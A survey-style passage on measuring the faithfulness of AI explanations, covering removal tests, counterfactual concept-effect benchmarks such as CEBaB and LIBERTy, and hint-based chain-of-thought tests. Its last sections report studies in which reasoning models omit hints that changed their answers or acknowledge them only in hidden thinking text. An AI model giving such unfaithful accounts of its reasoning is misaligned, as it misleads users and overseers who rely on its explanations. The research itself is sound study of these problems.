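Keeping the original model and filling the gap with less unusual values takes less compute than retraining. ROAD, a successor to ROAR, estimates each missing pixel from its surroundings and adds some noise. *H-Sets* (2026) uses ROAD to avoid both the artefacts of ordinary deletion and the compute needed for retraining. ROAD may not solve the problem with shapes, since Song and colleagues found that blurring improved scores on their version of it in 78 of 81 comparisons.

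Natural replacements also change what is tested, which becomes whether the removed part matters beyond what the rest of the input already suggests. If a program fills in the missing age on the CV from the graduation year, it may well write "57". The model's score would then hardly move, even though the score depends heavily on age. A blank removes more of the information but looks less natural, so the evaluator has to balance these two problems.

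Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, also object to deletion because it can reject a faithful explanation. For example, a model might label two reviews that differ only in their last word, calling the one that ends in "good" positive and the one that ends in "bad" negative because of those words. Deleting the last word makes the reviews identical, so the model must give both the same label. Only one label changes, so the test rejects the explanation for the other review, even though both explanations are equally faithful.

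Ge and colleagues replace the named features with different values instead. They search for replacements that change the model's answer, then divide the share of successful changes by the average distance between the original and the altered input. An explanation scores well if small changes to the features it names can change the answer. For the CV, this means trying 34 in place of 58, as the recruiter did. The test checks whether another value would have led to a different decision, which is close to what a rejected applicant wants to know. But because the method searches for a value that succeeds, a feature could score well because of one unusual replacement, even if ordinary changes to it make no difference.

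### Models that can handle missing input

Developers can also train the model on texts with missing words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this with RoBERTa, a language model originally trained to fill in masked words. Ordinary fine-tuning for a task such as classifying reviews uses complete texts. The paper's "masked fine-tuning" also includes texts with masked words, so that they are not unusual inputs for the finished model. A statistical test confirmed that they weren't, and performance didn't fall on any of 16 datasets.

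Training a model on inputs with gaps gives a removal test a much clearer meaning, but only for models trained this way. If a company already uses an ordinary CV model, an evaluator who fine-tunes a copy on such inputs will learn what the copy relies on. The copy may be just as accurate as the original but rely on different words, particularly since training with gaps rewards a model for finding the same information in several places.

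*F-Fidelity* (2024) also aims to make removal tests robust to unfamiliar inputs. The paper degraded explanations step by step with random changes, and its test ranked them by degradation more accurately than existing tests did on images, text and time series. Simple replacement is still common. *What Helps—and What Hurts* sets image patches to zero, and *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) replaces pixels with the average colour of the dataset.

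### How much the criteria disagree in practice

Disagreements between these tests are easy to find outside toy models. Chan and colleagues had four methods explain why a classifier labeled the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" positive. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, ranked last of the four on sufficiency but first on a criterion that counts how many of the top words an evaluator must delete before the predicted class changes. That count also depends on what the model predicts for an empty text. If it predicts positive, deleting words will rarely change a review's label to negative, however good the explanation is.

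Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, partly because these measures distinguished real explanations from random ones well. They also need only about 5 runs of the model per explanation, compared with 39 for the deletion count and 87 for criteria that remove or add one word at a time.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured disagreement on a larger scale. They used 10,000 small photographs, one classifier, four heat-map methods and an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the classifier. They computed AOPC in both removal orders. For a third score, they altered one pixel at a time and correlated the change in output with the pixel's importance. For each method, they checked whether the three scores rose and fell together across images.

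| Scores compared | Range of correlations across methods |
|---|---|
| Most relevant first: average colour and random colours | 0.57 to 0.77 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.11 to 0.77 |
| One pixel at a time and most relevant first | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| One pixel at a time and least relevant first | −0.22 to −0.09 |

Even changing only the replacement colour gave correlations well below 1. The values for removing the least relevant pixels first are harder to interpret because a lower score is better in that order. If these are correlations of the raw scores, as the formulas suggest, then 0.77 means that an image with a good result in one order tends to have a bad result in the other. This may be because the classifier's score for a hard-to-classify image falls quickly whichever pixels are removed first.

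The ranking of methods also reversed with the order of replacement. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient × input or SHAP did best, depending on the replacement colour. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient × input came last. The edge detector doesn't use the classifier, so it can't explain the classifier faithfully. It did well because it ranks areas of flat colour lowest, and painting over those with the average colour removes little that helps to identify the object.

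Tomsett and colleagues also used Krippendorff's α to check whether each criterion ranked the methods consistently from image to image. An α of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means random ones. The highest value was 0.48, below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum. This is less damaging than the reversal, because one method may really be more faithful on some images and another on others. But it makes a method's average score a poor guide to any single heat map. The study covers only one model and one task. Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof that such failures can happen and do not estimate how common they are.

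Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three criteria on five tabular datasets, such as records of credit applicants, and found "little consensus". One criterion, PGI, adds noise to the k most important features and measures the change in the prediction. Another alters features in order of importance and tracks the model's performance. The third gives higher scores to explanations that resemble the other candidates, without removing anything from the input, so a bad explanation could score well if most of the candidates are bad.

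The two removal tests disagree less than the paper's conclusion suggests. PGI and the performance curve gave the same top three explanations, in the same order, for all five datasets. Only the similarity criterion gave different results. But when Barr and colleagues made explanations steadily worse by shuffling more and more of them between inputs, the performance curve tracked the decline and PGI did not.

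Which explanations scored best on PGI also depended on the choice of k. On a dataset of emails with 57 features, Barr and colleagues used Integrated Gradients with several reference inputs. Comparing each email with examples of the opposite class gave the best PGI score for k up to 11, comparing it with a sample of the training data was best for k from 12 to 41, and comparing it with the median email was best for larger k. The model, the explanations and the kind of noise were the same for every k.

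## Measuring the effect of a concept with counterfactual texts

Deleting "58" from a CV doesn't remove the applicant's age, which other details can also reveal. To measure the effect of age itself, an evaluator needs a counterfactual CV. The model's output on that counterfactual text minus its output on the original estimates the individual causal concept effect:

ICaCE = f(counterfactual text) − f(original text).

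The causal concept effect is the corresponding difference for the whole population of texts:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where f is the explained model, X is a text, and the intervention changes concept C from c to c′. Evaluators compare a local explanation with the individual effect and a global explanation with the average effect.

For the 58-year-old applicant, the individual effect of changing the age to 34 is the total effect of 14 points. A classifier returns a probability for each class instead of a single score, so the effect is a list of changes in probability, one per class, that add up to zero.

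### Two scores for an explanation

In this invented example, a model assigns each CV one of three ratings. The evaluator measures the effects of two changes for one applicant, and an explanation method estimates the same effects without using the counterfactual texts.

| Change | Source of the numbers | Weak | Qualified | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 58 to 34 | Measured | −0.25 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
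| Age 58 to 34 | Explanation | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| High school to bachelor's degree | Measured | −0.35 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| High school to bachelor's degree | Explanation | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |

Error distance is how far the explanation's list is from the measured one, so a perfect explanation scores 0. Abraham and colleagues use three versions of it. The Euclidean distance depends on both the direction and the size of the effect, the cosine distance only on its direction, and the norm difference only on its overall size. For age, these are 0.12, 0.02 and 0.11. Toker and colleagues report the mean of the three, which is 0.08 here.

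Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the explanation ranks two effects correctly. For "weak", the measured effect of age minus that of education is +0.10, and the explanation's difference is +0.15, so the signs agree. They also agree for "outstanding" (−0.05 and −0.20) but not for "qualified" (−0.05 and +0.05). The explanation scores 2/3, while random signs would score about 1/2. An explanation that halves every effect still ranks them correctly, so this measure also works for methods whose importance scores have no natural unit.

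The idea comes from Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), who argue in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* that order-faithfulness is necessary for faithfulness, though they don't claim it is sufficient. If an explanation ranks gender below experience when gender has the larger effect on a hiring model, it misdescribes how the model decides, even if the rest of the explanation is correct.

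Gat and colleagues also prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. Non-causal methods, which they define as any function of the observed data, can fail to be. For any process that produces texts, they construct a slightly different process with a hidden confounder, and a different model, so that the order of the two true effects is reversed but the non-causal method returns the same explanation, which can't be right in both cases.

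The first part of the theorem assumes that the approximate counterfactuals produce, on average, the same predictions as texts from a real intervention. Whether edits by a person or a language model meet that condition has to be tested empirically. The second part shows only that a non-causal method fails in at least one case, which does not mean that it usually fails.

### Restaurant reviews and a simple baseline

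For years, the counterfactual texts were hard to obtain. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) considers a classifier that judges the sentiment of news articles. If articles about a controversial politician also contain harsh adjectives, a correlation can't show whether the classifier responds to the politician or to the adjectives. Rewriting the article around another politician would help, but Feder and colleagues judged that text generators couldn't yet do this without changing other aspects of the text. Instead, they trained a second copy of the language model to "forget" one concept while retaining related ones, and compared the classifier's behaviour with the two copies.

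CEBaB, the benchmark of restaurant reviews rewritten by crowdworkers, made it possible to compare such methods on natural text. It covers four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each can be positive, negative or unmentioned. Abraham and colleagues added a deliberately simple baseline. To estimate what would happen if the food were bad, it picks another real review with bad food and otherwise the same concept values, as predicted by a classifier, and takes the difference in the model's output. This is a form of matching. The errors for one model, BERT, predicting one to five stars were:

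| Method | Euclidean | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Matching on concepts (the baseline) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner: regression of the output on concept labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP: removes the concept from internal states | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV: sensitivity to a concept's internal direction | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
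| ConceptSHAP: Shapley values for concepts | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

No method beat the baseline on all three measures, and ConceptSHAP was worse than random guessing on two. Part of the gap arises because the baseline and S-Learner use the direction of the change and the predicted values of the other concepts, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM use neither. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to those three, but a user who wants to know how bad food would change a rating still gets a better answer from the baseline.

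The human edits are noisy. Crowdworkers nearly always made the requested change (99% of the edits have a majority label that matches the goal), but keeping everything else constant was harder. In one pair from the dataset, the ambiance is negative in "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and unmentioned in "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!". The majority rating goes from one star to five, although the average effect of this kind of change is 0.91 stars. CEBaB also has 176 cases where the same review was edited twice for the same goal. In most of these, the two edits' majority ratings differ by at most one star. That is reassuring about averages, but one star is still a sizeable error for an individual effect.

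### Explanation methods that use counterfactual texts

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses CEBaB's edited training reviews, which the methods in the table did not. A causal proxy model is a second model trained with two objectives. Given an original review, it should return the explained model's output on that review. Given the same review plus a marker such as "food becomes negative", it should return the explained model's output on the edited review. After training, it can estimate an effect without any edited text. A variant uses designated internal states instead of a marker to represent the change.

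Wu and colleagues trained proxies on either human edits or existing reviews that had the required concept values. For BERT, the proxy with the added marker had a Euclidean error of 0.45 when trained on human edits and 0.63 when trained on existing reviews, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. They conclude that the quality of the counterfactual training texts matters. This is plausible because an existing review differs from the original in many irrelevant ways. But the references were also human edits, so a proxy trained on human edits may partly have learned how crowdworkers rewrite reviews.

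Gat and colleagues tested the more direct approach of having a language model write the counterfactual when an explanation is needed. The prompt names the concept to change and the confounders to keep fixed. Averaged over five explained models and the three distances, ChatGPT's error was 0.32 without examples and 0.30 with a few. The best matching method, which the researchers trained with the help of ChatGPT's edits, had an error of 0.52, but matching is up to 1,000 times faster.

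The lowest error, 0.28, came from T5-base, a much smaller model trained on pairs of original reviews and human edits. As with the proxies, this could mean that T5 had learned to produce better counterfactuals or just to edit like the people who wrote the references. The benchmark can't distinguish the two, because its score is the distance from what a human editor produced. When the matching method could choose from a collection that included the reference texts, its error fell to 0.09.

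### LIBERTy: counterfactuals from a specified process

Toker and colleagues designed LIBERTy to avoid this dependence on editors. They created the entire process that produces the texts so they could intervene on it and record the result.

They first draw a causal graph over the concepts and write an equation for each one. In the CV dataset, age, gender and race affect education. Age and education affect work experience, and further equations cover socioeconomic status, volunteering, certificates and the candidate's quality. Education, for example, is

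0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise,

rounded to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). For a woman (coded 0) in the oldest age group (2) with race coded 2, and with the noise at its mean of 0.35, this is 1.95, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. An intervention that moves her to the youngest group (0) gives 1.15, a bachelor's degree. The noise stays the same, since it represents the background conditions of her case. Carrying the change through the other equations, also with noise at its mean, gives:

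| Concept | Aged 45–55 | Aged 24–32 |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Master's | Bachelor's |
| Work experience | 11–25 years | 2–5 years |
| Socioeconomic status | High | Medium |
| Volunteering | Yes | No |
| Certificates | Yes | No |
| Quality | Recommended | Not recommended |

GPT-4o then turns the values into a personal statement. Its prompt also contains a persona, with details such as a career motivation and a family anecdote, and a template, which is a narrative outline derived from a real personal statement. For the counterfactual, GPT-4o writes a new text from the changed values with the same persona and template. It runs at temperature zero, meaning that it always picks the most probable next token. Otherwise the two texts could differ because of random choices that weren't held fixed.

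The other two datasets work in the same way. One contains interviews between a nurse and a personnel officer, from which the model being explained predicts whether the nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work. The other contains posts to a medical forum, which the model classifies as migraine, sinusitis or influenza. In the graph for the medical posts, the arrows run from the disease to the symptoms, so intervening on a symptom leaves the disease unchanged. The average text length is 311 to 351 words, depending on the dataset, and each dataset has roughly 900 to 1,300 pairs of an original text and its counterfactual.

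Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on the generated data, and prompted Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without further training. Of the eight explanation methods, five use matching and average the effects from the three closest texts. They differ in what counts as close. ConceptSHAP, the eighth method, gives only global explanations. These are the results of the other seven for individual effects:

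| Method | Error distance (low is good) | Order-faithfulness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching: encoder fine-tuned on the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching: predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching: predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching: general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching: pretrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
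| LEACE: erases the concept from internal states | 0.65 | 0.46 |

(LEACE ran only on the medical posts and the fine-tuned models.)

The winning method uses a DeBERTa model fine-tuned to predict the label, such as the quality of a CV, and looks for texts with similar internal representations. Some of its lead probably comes from its resemblance to one of the explained models, which is also a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on that label. Its error on that model is 0.16, against 0.34 for the next-best method. On GPT-4o, a proprietary model, the method still comes first, but its advantage is small, with an error of 0.48 against 0.52.

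The order-faithfulness of the generated counterfactuals is 0.49, about what random signs would give. On the medical posts with Llama it is only 0.10, too low for random misranking to explain. This is probably because many of Gemini's edits left Llama's output unchanged, so the explanation assigned equal effects to two changes whose measured effects differed, which the measure counts as disagreement. Matching is less prone to such ties because it averages three texts.

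Averaging over the whole dataset also makes the generated counterfactuals more accurate. For global explanations, Toker and colleagues ranked concepts by their average effect and checked whether each pair was in the right order. On the nurse interviews, the generated counterfactuals ordered 77% of pairs correctly, compared with 86% for the best matching method. For GPT-4o, they ordered 20 of 21 pairs correctly. On the medical posts, they still did poorly, at 48% compared with 88%.

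Researchers can also use the counterfactual pairs to study the models themselves. Toker and colleagues found that Llama and GPT-4o often respond less to demographic concepts than the fine-tuned models do, and suggest that developers trained this sensitivity out of Llama and GPT-4o. The CV results fit that explanation, but GPT-4o also responds less than DeBERTa to education and certificates. In the nurse interviews, GPT-4o responds to race more strongly than any other model, though race is listed in its prompt as a factor linked to violence.

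### Why the ranking reversed

Generated counterfactuals won clearly on CEBaB and lost on LIBERTy. These are the mean error distances for comparable methods, with a single match per text on CEBaB and three on LIBERTy:

| Method | CEBaB | LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals from a prompted language model | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.49 |
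| Matching with an encoder fine-tuned on the label | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the references. People wrote CEBaB's counterfactuals by making limited edits to existing texts, and language models do the same when asked for a counterfactual. A small error on CEBaB would then show that the model edits like a person. Toker and colleagues even say that evaluation with human-written counterfactuals does not assess causal effects.

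One experiment by Gat and colleagues is evidence against the literal version of this explanation. They built another benchmark from tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change, and GPT-4, not a human, wrote the reference counterfactuals by changing the apparent age, gender or job of the writer. ChatGPT's counterfactuals still had a lower error than the best matching method, 0.39 against 0.59. A broader version of the explanation could still be true, because GPT-4 produced its references by editing the tweets. Generated edits may do better because the reference is also an edit, whoever made it. Gat and colleagues caution that models wrote both sets of texts, and both models came from OpenAI. In LIBERTy, GPT-4o wrote the references and Google's Gemini wrote the edits.

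The references also differ in what they measure. In the graphs for CEBaB and the tweets, the concepts don't affect each other, so it is correct for an editor to change only one of them. In LIBERTy, changing one concept also changes the concepts it affects, and the reference measures the total effect. If Gemini makes the applicant younger but leaves the master's degree and the long career in place, the edit measures something close to a direct effect, so it could receive a large error even if it is flawless.

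This difference should matter least on the medical posts, where five of the seven symptoms affect no other symptom. Yet the generated counterfactuals had their highest error there, 0.67, compared with 0.47 on the nurse interviews and 0.52 on the CVs. So unchanged mediators can't be the main reason for the failure across all three datasets.

They may still contribute on the CVs. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts there, using the three fine-tuned models. The error was 0.59 when the prompt mentioned only the requested change and 0.57 when it also listed the confounders to keep and the mediators that might need adjusting. Toker and colleagues call this second prompt the best and use it everywhere else, but another prompt had a lower error, 0.54. They describe that prompt as fixing all other concepts, although its wording allows causally linked concepts to change. So allowing Gemini to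 adjust the mediators reduced the error only a little. However, Gemini didn't have the equations, so it couldn't work out how much education or experience should change for a younger applicant.

The effects of length and the number of concepts are harder to assess, because LIBERTy's datasets are similar in both respects. Generated edits did better than matching on short reviews and tweets and worse on texts of over 300 words, which is consistent with an effect of length. A model can rewrite a one-sentence review almost completely, while a local edit to a long statement leaves most of GPT-4o's original wording. Having more concepts should, if anything, make matching worse, since it is harder to find another text that agrees on seven properties than on three. But it might also make generated edits worse, because the editor has more to keep consistent.

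Matching also has some advantage because it averages three matches, while Toker and colleagues describe no averaging for the generated edits. On CEBaB, averaging ten texts instead of using one reduced the error from 0.58 to 0.49 for matching on concept values, but only from 0.32 to 0.29 for ChatGPT's counterfactuals. Averaging could explain part of the gap between Gemini and the weaker matching methods, but it is unlikely to explain the whole 0.21 gap between Gemini and the best matching method.

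None of these explanations fully accounts for the bottom row of the table, where matching with an encoder fine-tuned on the label did no better than picking a random review on CEBaB but came first on LIBERTy. A bias towards human-like edits could explain why generated counterfactuals fell, but not why this method overtook the other matching methods, which also use existing texts. Toker and colleagues credit its task-specific representations, but the encoder on CEBaB had those too.

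When the explained model was GPT-4o and the texts were CVs, Gemini's generated counterfactuals still had the lowest error of any method, 0.43 compared with 0.50 for matching with the fine-tuned encoder. So the reversal depends on the explained model as well as on the references.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The comparison between CEBaB and LIBERTy changes everything at once. A better experiment would start from LIBERTy's original texts and change one feature at a time, with the same explained models and methods throughout:

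| Change to the experiment | If generated counterfactuals catch up, the cause was |
|---|---|
| Editors write the references from the full list of new concept values | A reward for similar editing |
| Gemini receives the correct new values of the mediators | Unchanged mediators |
| GPT-4o writes two-sentence versions of every text | Text length |
| The graph has only four concepts | The number of concepts |
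| Gemini writes three counterfactuals per text, and the evaluator averages them | Unequal averaging |

The first change would directly test the claim about human-written references. The editors would need the original text and the same values that GPT-4o receives, including the mediators, so that the edited and regenerated references describe the same counterfactual applicant. Half of the editors should be people and half language models. If generated counterfactuals did well against both kinds of edit but badly against the regenerated texts, the bias would come from editing in general. If they did well only against the human edits, the bias would be specific to people, as Toker and colleagues claim.

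Researchers could partly test the mediator explanation without new texts. In the CV dataset, volunteering and certificates affect the quality label but no other concept. Researchers could compute the errors for these two separately and compare them with the errors for age and education. A gap of similar size for both groups would be further evidence against the mediator explanation.

The results would show which methods score well against each reference, but not which reference is correct. That depends on which effect of age the evaluator wants to measure. A careful edit is the better reference for the direct effect, while the total effect requires a text in which education and experience change with age.

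### The limits of an invented process

LIBERTy's counterfactuals are exact for the process that Toker and colleagues specified, in which GPT-4o writes the texts. Toker and colleagues call these counterfactuals "silver" rather than "gold" because both the process and the texts are synthetic. They expect this to matter less as language models write more of the texts that other models judge, but a benchmark written entirely by GPT-4o is still limited evidence about CVs that people wrote.

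Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee that only the intended concepts change. In one published pair of CVs, the only listed value that changes is socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the new CV also mentions opportunities to lead teams, which the original doesn't. A model that gives higher scores for leadership would then show an effect of socioeconomic status. Under LIBERTy's definition this is a real effect, because changing the value caused GPT-4o to write something different. An employer asking whether the model favours wealthier applicants would probably call it an artefact.

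The graph is also invented, although the one for nurses is adapted from a published study and the others draw on real statistics and medical knowledge. Toker and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the evaluation, since an explanation has to be faithful to the model, not to the world. Their argument is convincing for direct effects, but a total effect depends on how strongly age changes education and experience, which the invented equations determine. The measured effect of age on GPT-4o's ratings is valid for LIBERTy's applicants, but other equations could give a different effect for the same model. They could also change which explanation method performs best, particularly when one of the methods relies on finding similar texts from the same process.

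Thirteen people checked the quality of the texts. On five-point scales, they gave average scores of 4.85 for fluency, 4.79 for coherence, and 4.44 for how plausible each pair was as an original and its counterfactual. They found 94.2% of the concept values in the texts overall, but only 84.7% in the CVs, where the pairs also scored lowest for plausibility, at 4.07. If a value is missing from the text, an intervention on it may never reach the explained model. Toker and colleagues say that the faithfulness of the evaluation doesn't depend on these ratings, but the ratings help show whether an effect labelled "age" or "education" corresponds to something a reader could recognise in the CV.

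## Interventions on written explanations and chains of thought

A written explanation such as "the applicant lacks experience" contains no number that an evaluator can compare with a measured effect. To test such explanations, researchers change the input, the reasoning text or the model's internal workings, and check whether the explanation fits the resulting output.

### Hints and inserted words

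In the simplest test, researchers add something to the input and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions the addition. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, and Atanasova and colleagues inserted adjectives or adverbs at random positions. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports that the models in Turpin and colleagues' study rarely mentioned the biasing features, even when these changed the answer.

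*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an inserted word. Asked why Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, a model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. When "secretly" is inserted, it answers that Jordan wants to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer would mention the secrecy, while an unfaithful one might still describe Jordan as generous.

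Hints can also test whether a chain of thought mentions what changed the model's answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) first record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. They then randomly choose a different option and add a hint that favors it, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, and the chain of thought passes if it mentions the hint. Two other hints put the chosen option in the question's metadata or mark it with black squares. For three small models, at least 80% of the chains failed for every combination of dataset and hint, and nearly all failed with the metadata and black-square hints.

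Chen and colleagues gave such hints to reasoning models in their 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young cites their finding that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 39% of the time. Matton and colleagues' *Walk the Talk?*, also from 2025, changes whole concepts instead of single words. For the CV, this would mean changing every indication of the applicant's age. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that Matton and colleagues found models less faithful on ethical issues, but that their method produces medically inconsistent patients when applied to breast cancer records.

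A test that looks only at changed answers rewards a model for mentioning everything. Suppose an evaluator adds a detail to each of 100 CVs and gets these results:

| Rating | Explanation mentions the detail | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | 15 | 5 |
| Unchanged | 60 | 20 |

The explanation mentions the detail in 75% of the cases where it mattered, which looks good, but also in 75% of the cases where it didn't. Cheah and colleagues therefore use Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an addition changed the decision and whether the explanation mentions it. Here it is

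(15 × 20 − 5 × 60) / √(20 × 80 × 75 × 25) = 0.

Some versions of the word test count an unchanged answer as a pass. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* objects that this measures how robust the model is to odd insertions. The chat models in that study kept their answer in 10% to 70% of cases.

Cheah and colleagues also trained two models with a reward for mentioning an addition if and only if it changed the decision. Phi-CCT rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a dataset that wasn't used in training. In a separate experiment, they trained models to predict which additions changed their own decisions. The predictions became fairly accurate, with correlations above 0.66, but the models' explanations still didn't mention the influential additions. So a model may be able to identify an influence and still leave it out of its explanation. The reward training generalised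 poorly to other kinds of additions. Llama showed some transfer from inserted words to user opinions, but none in the other direction, and Qwen showed none in either. A high score after training may therefore be weak evidence that a model will report kinds of influence it wasn't trained on.

### What counts as a mention

Researchers can measure whether a hint changed a model's answer without interpreting the explanation, but deciding whether the explanation mentions the hint often takes judgment. Young compared three ways of making that decision, using 10,276 cases in which one of 12 open-weight reasoning models had switched to a hinted answer. The first method searches the chain of thought for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second runs the same search and has three language models vote on the chains without a match. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the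 hint served as a reason for the answer. The first method classified 74.4% of the chains as faithful, the second 82.6% and the third 69.7%.

The gap between the second and third methods depends heavily on the type of hint:

| Hint | Search and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person suggests the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
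| Metadata contains the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Grading code reveals the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| The answer comes from improper access | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

(The table omits the search alone because the rates Young gives by hint type average about 82%, which doesn't match the overall 74.4%.)

Two methods can also produce similar overall rates but different results for individual chains. For the grading code, the rates differ by only 2.9 percentage points, but the two methods give different results in 19% of the cases.

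Most of the disagreement about personal suggestions comes from chains that mention the professor's answer, present a careful analysis, and then report reaching the same answer. The text search counts these as faithful because they mention the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 counts them as unfaithful because they don't give the professor's opinion as a reason. Young finds both readings defensible. The stricter one is closer to the definition of faithfulness because the model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached the new one independently is probably false. But the mention would still warn a reader that the professor's opinion may have influenced the answer.

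However, the strict reading leaves more to the judge's interpretation. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 counted a remark about the "expected format" as an implicit reference to the metadata. The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 under search and vote but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. Young sensibly recommends reporting a range from several methods, but without human labels there is no way to tell from the study which end of the range is closer to the truth.

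Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge, a smaller language model, with their own annotations. It agreed with them 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions of the hint it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If these figures come from the same sample, about 16% of the chains mentioned the hint, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the annotators 84% of the time. They repeated their main comparisons using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

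The result also depends on which text the evaluator reads. Many reasoning models write a thinking text first and then an answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in the thinking text but not in the answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. A user who sees only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

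### Omitted factors

An explanation that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought can't include every influence because it has to compress a computation spread across the whole network into a short text. On this view, the hint test wrongly classifies incomplete explanations as unfaithful.

This is a good defence of an explanation that leaves out minor factors. It works less well for the hint test, which selects cases where the hint changed the answer. An applicant whose rating depended on age would have good reason to object to the explanation "lacks experience", even though experience had some effect.

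Zaman and Srivastava also try to separate the two problems by experiment. They generate 128 responses per question and estimate the probability that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. If n responses switched to the hinted answer and c of these mention the hint, the probability for one question is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For one model, Gemma 3 4B, this "faithful@k" score reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 with the professor's hint. It barely rose with the metadata or the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as evidence of incompleteness, since more attempts bring out a mention that was missing from the first.

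But the score rises with k whenever a model occasionally mentions the hint. If every response had an independent 13% chance of a mention, the probability of at least one mention in 16 responses would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. The flat curves for the other hints could mean that the chance of a mention is close to zero. The experiment shows that the model can mention the professor, but a user normally sees one response, and most responses don't mention the hint.

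### Changing the reasoning text

Lanham and colleagues introduced a different family of tests in 2023. They change the chain of thought and check whether the model's answer changes with it:

- Truncation: if the model gives the same answer after half of the chain, it didn't need the rest.
- Added mistakes: another language model puts an error into one step, and a model that relies on that step should give a different answer.
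- Paraphrase: if rewording the chain changes the answer, something in the exact wording mattered besides its meaning.
- Filler: if a row of dots works as well as the chain, the content of the chain wasn't necessary.

The results are hard to interpret because a model can reach the same answer by several routes. In an invented example, a model writes that a 58-year-old has little experience and then gives a score of 41. An evaluator deletes that sentence and asks the model for the score again.

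| How the model arrives at 41 | Does the sentence give the main reason? | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| It weighs experience and relies on the sentence to do so | Yes | Changes |
| It weighs experience directly from the CV | Yes | Stays at 41 |
| It weighs age directly from the CV | No | Stays at 41 |
| Age leads it to write about inexperience, and it then relies on that sentence | No | Changes |

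A change in the score, or the lack of one, does not show whether the sentence gives the main reason. Cheah and colleagues make a related distinction between "causal faithfulness", where the answer depends on the text, and "explanatory faithfulness", where the text reflects how the model decided.

In many of Zaman and Srivastava's settings, over 20% of the chains that failed the hint test passed the filler test, meaning that the answer changed when they replaced the chain with dots. The highest figure for the small models was 60%, for Llama 3.2 3B with the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava count this as a disagreement between measures of faithfulness, but both results may be correct, because a chain can influence the answer while omitting the hint.

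They also split the hint's effect into direct and indirect parts, with the chain as the mediator. For the direct effect, they add the hint to the question but keep the chain that the model wrote without it. For the indirect effect, they leave the question unhinted and insert the chain that the model wrote after seeing the hint. If p(question, chain) is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are

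direct = E[p(hinted, original chain) − p(original, original chain)]

indirect = E[p(original, hinted chain) − p(original, original chain)].

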